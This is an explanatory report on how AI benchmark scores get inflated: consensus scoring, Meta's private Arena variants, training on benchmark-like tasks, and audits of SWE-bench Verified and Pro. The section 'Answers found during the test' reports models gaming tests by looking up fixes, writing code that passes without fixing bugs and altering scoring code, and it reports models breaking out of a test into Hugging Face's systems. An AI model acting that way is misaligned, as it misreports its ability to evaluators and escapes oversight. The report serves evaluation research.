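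The higher scores come from a method called consensus, or *cons@64*. The model answers the question 64 times, and the tester submits the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and gives each wrong answer at most 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 64 attempts the right answer will appear about 26 times and the most common wrong answer about six times, so the consensus will almost always be right. Consensus does not help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

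A customer could also use consensus, because it does not require knowing the right answer, as counting a question as solved when any attempt succeeds does. Consensus uses about 64 times as much computing as a single attempt. Reporting a consensus score is legitimate, but if it is compared with a competitor's single-attempt score, the gap reflects different computing budgets as well as different models.

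A disagreement over OpenAI's o1 had a similar cause. In a blog post on leaderboards, Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, using a different setup from OpenAI's, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says OpenAI's setup could perhaps be justified, but considers it gaming because it made comparison with other systems meaningless.

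### Llama 4 and the model that Meta did not release

Jim Fan had recommended the Chatbot Arena, which compares two models blind, in 2024 as an alternative to tests that developers could train for. Visitors to the site write the questions and vote for the better answer, so the questions change constantly and there is no answer key to leak. The Arena began as a university project, later operated as LMArena and is now called Arena. According to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment by April 2025.

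The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for games and sports. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving out ties, is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. The method accounts for opponents' strength, so the Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

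Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in early April 2025 and let anyone download them. It advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", a phrase Willison admitted missing at first in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and had not released it.

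LMArena said it would change its rules and that Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes on Llama 4, along with the models' answers, and added the downloadable Maverick to the site, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025). On April 12 the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The Decoder (2025) cautioned that score differences on the Arena were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which uses an index combining many benchmarks, the released model ranked 15th of 101 at launch, a respectable result but little support for second place.

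A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". A rumour had spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it and blamed the uneven quality users were seeing on software that still needed adjustment.

Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His remark implies that Meta mixed models in its published scores beyond the Arena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle, because choosing a different model for each test is not the same as training on the questions. LeCun did not witness much of the work directly. He said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's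 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and he gave the interview while leaving the company on bad terms.

### Private variants on the Chatbot Arena

Meta had at least mentioned the variant that earned Maverick's rating. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested many other variants on the Arena without announcing them. Developers could submit unreleased models under code names, learn their ratings privately, and publish only the one they preferred.

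Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this. They had begun asking questions in November 2024, after noticing that the site rarely showed one of Cohere's models to voters. The study covered about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, mainly between January 2024 and April 2025. Its data included public Arena records, old copies of the leaderboard, and questions the Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

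None of these revealed other companies' private tests, because the Arena removed those votes from the data it published. So between January and March 2025 the team used a program to visit the site about 150 times a day and collected 5,864 comparisons, which the Arena calls battles. In most of them, the program asked both models who they were and who had trained them. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the program's votes should not have affected the ratings. As an extra precaution, the program then asked questions such as what the capital of England is and voted for a tie.

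Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and seven to Amazon. Another 16 Meta models appeared on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found no private models from universities. The NeurIPS conference version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, no longer names Meta in its summary and refers instead to "one provider".

A model's account of its own origins is imperfect evidence. Some of the Arena's own experimental models called themselves ChatGPT, and 14 private models remained unidentified. One of the models counted as Meta's named the company in 73 replies, but two others did so in only one reply each. The count may therefore be off by a few. The period also included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had more reason than usual to test models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the study's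 claims, but not this count.

LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that every developer could submit as many as the site had room for. By LMArena's count, Cohere had tested nine such models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Testing unreleased models was common, whether or not smaller developers knew about it. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, compared with evaluations of just over 400 public models.

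### How much picking the best adds

If a developer submits 27 equally good variants, their ratings will still differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The average is 0.56 standard errors for the best of two, 1.54 for the best of ten, and 2.25 for the best of fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few variants.

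Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several variants' ratings is higher on average than a single variant's rating if there is any random variation. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant's rating is no higher than x. The chance that all N independent ratings are no higher than x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. The best rating is therefore more likely than a single rating to exceed any such x, so its average is higher.

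Converting this into Arena points requires the standard error, which is about 347/√n points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, ignoring ties and any error in the opponents' ratings. The standard error is therefore 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. Picking the best of 27 identical variants would add about 22 points after 1,000 votes each, or 13 after 3,000. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, slightly below the 14 that this calculation gives.

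The team demonstrated the effect by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. LMArena was right, which is why a developer who could publish only the higher rating would gain from luck alone.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains. The body of their study reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but the section's summary gives about 100 points from ten. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Picking the best variant would add that much only if the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points in the first case and 65 in the second, both far more than the random error in the votes. LMArena complained that the researchers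 had chosen the spread of ratings arbitrarily and that the result had nothing to do with the real site.

Real variants are not identical, though, and the differences between them matter. Let σ be the standard error of the votes and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. If both follow normal distributions, the best of 27 will on average score 2.0 × √(τ² + σ²) above the family's average. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With a standard error of 10 points, the lead divides as follows:

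| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Lead of the best score over the family average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 points | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 points | 36 | 9 |

As the variants become more different, picking the best raises the published score by more, but less of the gain comes from luck. Much of the disagreement arises because LMArena measured the luck, which it found to be small, while Singh and colleagues were concerned with the whole advantage. They were concerned because a developer with many variants could outrank another whose models were better on average but who submitted only one. When they entered two different versions of another Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, the versions were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. One pair is not enough to estimate how much variants usually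 differ.

LMArena argued that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This is a good defence if customers get the published model and want the same things as Arena voters. A variant chosen for its Arena rating may be better at pleasing people in short conversations but no better at long documents or accounting. More votes would remove the luck from the results in the table, but would not show whether a variant's real advantage carries over to other uses.

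### Who receives the users' questions

A developer whose model answers questions on the Arena can keep the questions. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data by counting how often its models had appeared in battles. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models whose weights anyone could download and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. Two models answer each question, so these are shares of appearances rather than of distinct questions.

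LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%.

The imbalance came partly from how often the site chose each model. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in about 34% of sampled battles, while Reka, a small company, peaked at 3.3%. The daily samples were small, and OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 recorded battles, on the day after GPT-4.5 launched. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Private variants also increased a developer's share of the questions users asked. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of Arena questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

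Past Arena questions help developers prepare their models for future tests because users send some of the same questions again. Of the questions sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Counting near copies raises the figure to 9%.

The team's best-known experiment measured the effect of training on such material. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters, changing only the proportion of training examples that came from Arena battles. Each copy then answered 500 questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test made from difficult Arena questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one.

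| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted 112% gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. The gain was 26.4 percentage points, which brought a weak model level with Llama 3.1 8B. It does not mean that the model's Arena rating would double. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in the experiment, and rejected it as evidence about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation is for models in general, and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

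Singh and colleagues interpreted the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. The experiment showed that the gains did not extend to a multiple-choice exam. It did not show whether the model had become better at answering ordinary people's questions in general, a real skill that MMLU does not measure. Testing this would require similar questions from people who do not use the Arena. Singh and colleagues also thought it likely that companies had trained on their Arena data, but the study did not show that any had.

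### Retired models and incomplete comparisons

The Arena also stops showing older models, and Singh and colleagues found that this could distort the rankings. They found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of models with downloadable weights had almost disappeared, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

The Bradley-Terry method can rank models that have never been compared directly, but it assumes that the contest stays the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald, Tom is probably better at chess than Ronald, but we can't infer who would win at tennis. Arena users' questions have changed considerably. The share in English fell from over 80% to nearly half between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that was retired early has a rating based on the old mix of questions.

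The team simulated 2,000 battles among four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one kind to the other halfway through. One model, D, usually lost to model B on the first kind and usually beat it on the second. When D retired at the halfway point, its rank fell and B's rose, because D did not compete on the tasks that suited it. The order of the other models changed too. The simulation shows that retirements can alter a ranking, but it does not measure how much they had altered the Arena's.

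### Changes to the Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena promised some changes in its reply, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the rules as of April 30, 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a model |
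| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, and the rules give no maximum |
| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportions | Arena has no such rule, and may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena shows new and leading ones more often and adjusts the ratings for this |
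| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also tried to reduce the effect of luck on ratings. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In 2025 LMArena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only when a developer had tested more than ten models at once. New votes shrink an advantage that a model gained by luck. If a model has a lucky advantage of 22 points after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces it to about 7 points.

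Other rules address what happened with Maverick. Arena ranks only models that the public can use or will soon be able to use. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the released version.

LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could recalculate the ratings. Readers can use these votes to check a released model's rating, but the rules do not require its developer to disclose how many other variants it tried.

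## Training towards tests and exploiting graders, 2025 to 2026

Arena's rules cover which models and ratings a developer may publish, but not how the developer trains its models. On December 19, 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* of his "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". He argued that training alone could make benchmark scores unreliable, even if nobody leaked a question or hid a test run, because developers can train a model on almost any kind of task that a computer can score, including the kinds that benchmarks use.

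### Practice tasks modelled on a benchmark

A language model first learns by predicting text. Developers then train it further by trial and reward, which engineers call reinforcement learning. With tasks that a computer can score, the training works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a task and a program that scores attempts. The task might be a piece of software with a bug, and the program might run tests that fail until someone fixes the bug.
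2. The model attempts the task many times.
3. The program scores each attempt.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failures.

The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use practice tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time at the start. With a 2% chance on each try, a model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

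Like a benchmark question, a practice task consists of instructions, tools and an automatic scorer. Barber and Denain's first example is a bug fix like those in SWE-bench Verified. They also say the company Prime Intellect offered to pay for practice tasks, including some based on prominent benchmarks.

Karpathy thought it inevitable that laboratories would build practice tasks close to the benchmarks, a habit known as *benchmaxxing*, and called training on the test set "a new art form". Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 bugs from popular Python projects. To raise its score, a developer could collect 2,000 other bugs from similar projects, write them up in the same format and train a model on them. A search of the training data for copied questions would find none. The score would still rise, partly because the model had become better at fixing bugs and partly because it had adapted to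 this kind of bug report and test.

A large developer can afford this practice. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 2,000 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends another $2,400 per task on computing. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments.

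Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, had described the same habit a month before Karpathy in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever said he had heard that every company had teams producing new training environments. He thought these teams "take inspiration from the evals", often without meaning to, because they want good scores on release day. This could help explain why models did well on hard tests but still made silly mistakes, such as fixing one bug by bringing back the previous one.

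Neither Karpathy nor Sutskever gave a measurement or a specific example. The interviews confirm that companies buy and sell tasks that resemble benchmarks, but they don't show how many points those tasks have added to any published score.

### When practice is cheating

Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. The first student has not cheated and is excellent at programming contests, but an employer who hired that student to design software would be misjudging what the contests measure.

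Training on the test questions is cheating if the developer knows about it and hides it. Most benchmarks do not forbid training on similar tasks, which is also how people prepare for exams. Such training also produces real ability. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), credits it with teaching models to break problems into steps. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as evidence of a wider ability that has not improved as much.

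One way to find out is to test the model on work that is less and less like the benchmark. An invented example shows what the results might look like:

| Test | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 40% | 75% |
| New bugs from the same projects | 40% | 74% |
| Bugs in other programming languages | 40% | 55% |
| Designing new features | 40% | 42% |

This developer's model does almost as well on new bugs from the same projects, so it has not memorised the benchmark. A matched set of new questions, such as the GSM1k arithmetic test, would therefore show no sign of memorisation. A company that maintains Python software would get nearly all of the advertised improvement, while one that wanted new features would get almost none.

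Patel suggested that developers could add more kinds of practice until they covered judgement and taste as well as contest problems. If the tasks covered most of a job, training for the test would be much the same as training for the job. Developers have moved partly in this direction. Barber and Denain found growing demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one supplier said that practice in mathematics did not transfer as well to other abilities. Karpathy's argument therefore applies most strongly to narrow benchmarks with a fixed format.

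Readers can't make this comparison themselves, because developers rarely describe their practice tasks. *AI in 2025*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the year's apparent progress "an unknown mixture" of general improvement, hidden contamination and training towards a small set of examples.

### SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to February 2026

SWE-bench Verified was the most prominent programming benchmark of this period. Its problems come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve it. The scorer then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

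Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and some reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one, and kept 500. It announced the result in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 13, 2024). OpenAI wanted a reliable measure partly for its safety policy, under which it tracks how well models can act without supervision.

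Companies soon put benchmark scores in their launch announcements, and customers used them to choose products. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether limitations in the models caused the remaining failures, and published its findings on February 23, 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

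OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the description does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
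| Tests check for extra features that the description does not request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the tests load a function named get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

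OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above the record of 80.9%. The audit was also much better at finding tests that reject good fixes than tests that accept poor ones, because it would have left out any problem that the model consistently passed with a poor fix.

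OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the solutions in training. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the total gain over the previous six months. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called edit_only in Django, a web framework. The problem description did not explicitly call for this setting, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added one like it around that time. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. A human Django expert might also know it, but the knowledge gave GPT-5.2 an advantage on a problem meant to test whether it could work out a fix.

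To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns per problem to get a model to repeat them. Another model judged how much each response revealed, and in the most serious cases a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so after seeing only a problem's identification number.

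OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so nobody can calculate how many points memorisation added. But the faulty tests increased its effect, because a model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce a function name that a model relying on the description has little chance of guessing. Higher scores near the top of the leaderboard could therefore reflect more memorisation.

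The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI might benefit from retiring the benchmark, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own model, and anyone can check the company's examples of faulty tests.

### SWE-bench Pro and the second retraction

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had built it in much the same way, from past changes to real software. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had searched there for memorised solutions and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix.

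Doubts about the new benchmark appeared almost at once. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported a SWE-bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but warned that laboratories had seen signs of memorisation. Anthropic reported its score for Claude Opus 4.7 with a similar footnote.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis. The researcher and the agents counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about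 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Models can pass broken tasks. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken, or at least 56 by the lower count of broken tasks. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. To pass a task whose tests are too strict, a model must guess correctly what they demand or know the original fix.

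OpenAI did not name another replacement but asked for benchmarks that experienced programmers write from scratch, because old bug reports and their tests were not meant as exam questions. DeepSWE follows this approach. People wrote its problems and tests for real projects without taking them from existing code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, likewise criticised older tests for checking exact names and unstated behaviour. Cognition had project maintainers choose the tasks for its own benchmark.

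Developers have also turned to their own private benchmarks. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was checked. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent a developer from training models on similar tasks, and for an internal benchmark the same company may write both the questions and the training tasks.

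### Answers found during the test

A model with tools can also inflate its score during the test itself. It may find the answer on the web or in something the testers left in the test environment by mistake. It may also earn a high score without doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but is otherwise useless. The training methods described above can encourage this because they reward whatever earns a high score. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of a practice task was that it resisted such exploits, although they thought models' behavior had improved over the previous year.

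CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own tests for such behaviour and published the results in December 2025. An AI tool read the logs, and people confirmed each successful case. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 had twice found the fix in a newer version of the software. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five problems with changes that satisfied the tests without fixing the bug. These cases added about 0.4 points to o3's score and 1 point to o4-mini's. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by looking up the answer in three cases, and o3 in one.

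CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks and that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in its Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. The tool may have missed some cases. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, mentions earlier examples from other testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen models change the tests or scoring code, and Scale AI had caught models searching for benchmark answers online.

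A later audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found much higher rates. In June 2026, its researchers had an AI agent read the logs of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro. According to gmagazine, the agent saw each problem and the model's actions, but not whether the attempt had passed. The website Hyrax (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor then reran the test without the projects' later history and with restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

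The 63% is the share of the model's passes in which it retrieved the fix, not the amount by which its score was inflated. With a score of 87.1%, the model passed about 637 tasks, so it retrieved the fix in about 400 of them. When Cursor sealed the environment, the model passed only about 103 fewer tasks. If it had retrieved the fix in all of those, it could solve about three quarters of the 400 without looking up the fix. The headline of Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) therefore exaggerates. The 14-point drop is a better estimate of the effect, but it may be too large, because restricting internet access can also cut a model off from manuals that a programmer would normally use. Sealing the environment also doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training.

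The effect varied between models, so an unsealed test favours those that tend to look things up and can change rankings as well as scores. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost the most, 20.7 points, which makes it harder to dismiss the audit as an attack on competitors.

The two audits examined different models, benchmarks and conditions, so comparing them can't show whether cheating became more common. Cursor found more cheating among newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relation between cheating and capability in the cybersecurity tests it reported on in July 2026. Every model it analysed had tried to cheat some of the time, and AISI thought the rate depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems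 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs.

Testers can prevent the simplest forms of cheating. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch runs the benchmark without network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Testers who report scores on the benchmark may therefore have given the same model very different opportunities to find the answers.

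### Scorers that accept bad work and reject good work

A scorer can also pass poor work when the model has made an honest attempt. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, would have rejected many of the models' changes that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR expressed the models' results relative to that figure.

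Scorers also make the opposite mistake, which leads a benchmark to understate what a model can do. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) selected 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and examined them step by step. In these benchmarks, a model operates websites and desktop programs. Two AI models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the AI models had disagreed.

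| Benchmark | Recorded failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. In one WebArena task, the model correctly listed the posts that recommended a single book, but the scorer marked its answer wrong. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, a search engine returned an error and another site required proof that the visitor was human. WorkArena, which checks specific records in the software, had no wrong verdicts, but 24 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of several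 percent.

The sample contained only recorded failures, so Dong and colleagues could not count the successes that the models did not deserve. Both kinds of error affect the score. If s is the published score, r the share of recorded failures that were really correct, and f the share of recorded successes that were really wrong, then

corrected score = s + r(1 − s) − fs

Excluding the broken tasks, r was 10.7% in the sample. At that rate, rejected correct work would hide 8.6 points of ability for a model with a published score of 20%, but only 2.1 points for a model at 80%, which has fewer failures to correct. Undeserved passes have a larger effect at high scores. At 80%, they would cancel the 2.1 hidden points if just 2.7% of passes were undeserved. Strict scorers are therefore a bigger concern than lenient ones for weak models, while the reverse is true near the top of a leaderboard.

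### What an outside audit can establish

Finding a way to cheat is much easier than proving that a score is too high. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of models that use tools. For each one, they considered three ways answers could reach a model: the answers might have been available for training, the model might be able to look them up during the test, or the test software might have revealed them by mistake.

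Yang and colleagues called a route open if they had confirmed a leak or if all the conditions for one were present. They called it partial if they had evidence for only some of the conditions, and closed only if they had complete evidence that nothing could get through.

| Route | Open | Partial | Unknown | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available for training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Available to look up during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
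| Leaked by the test software | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues did not rate a route as closed in any of the 27 assessments, partly because the rule was strict. They could not call a route closed if the developers or organisers had not kept the necessary records, even if no leak had happened. They confirmed leaks in four of the nine configurations, all of them through the test software and one of them in an older version.

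They also tested whether models knew more about SWE-bench Verified than about similar material. They paired 100 of its problems with 100 other bugs from the same projects, matched for date, length and complexity, and removed pairs in which the description gave the answer away. Without seeing the code, the models had to name up to three files that the fix would change. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the other bugs. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%.

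Both models did better on the benchmark, as they would if they had memorised it, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points. With the same gap, about 170 pairs would have raised the lower end to zero. A second experiment, in which the models tried to reproduce the original fixes, produced no usable result because its scorer was not reliable enough.

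Yang and colleagues concluded that their results did not establish contamination or inflated scores. The results do not rule them out either, since the interval includes large effects. The comparison bugs were also public, so the models may have memorised some of those, which would have made the gap smaller.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. A model that reproduces a fix word for word has almost certainly seen it, but it might have solved the problem anyway, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could with most of the fixes it looked up. Cursor measured how much looking up answers raised the score by cutting off access to them and running the test again. Nobody outside the developer can do the same for memorised answers, because that would require removing them from the training data and training the model again.

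## Unsolved mathematics problems as a test, July 2025 to July 2026

Outsiders cannot remove memorised answers from a model, but they can test it on unsolved mathematics problems, which have no answer key for a developer to train on or for the model to find online. Experts can also check a proof directly. If every step follows, the theorem is true no matter who or what wrote the proof. Many people who had stopped believing benchmark scores therefore took notice when AI companies began announcing solutions to open problems.

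A correct solution can still give a false impression of what the model did:

- Someone may have solved the problem long ago, in a paper that later mathematicians did not know about.
- A mathematician may have steered the model towards the important idea.
- The company may have tried hundreds of problems and announced only the successes.
- The problem may have stayed open because nobody had tried hard to solve it.

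In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) give a similar list, mostly from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". They add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same open problems, so a solution did not show when AI first became able to find it.

### Grading the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary school students, has an answer key, but its six problems are new each year. Contestants write full proofs worth up to seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, the minimum for a gold medal. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) describes this as matching the world's best high school students.

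The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers by the official marking scheme. OpenAI instead asked three former medallists to mark each proof, counted the points on which they agreed, and published the proofs. A DeepMind researcher objected that the official marking scheme was not public and that nobody could claim a medal without it, since one lost point would have meant silver.

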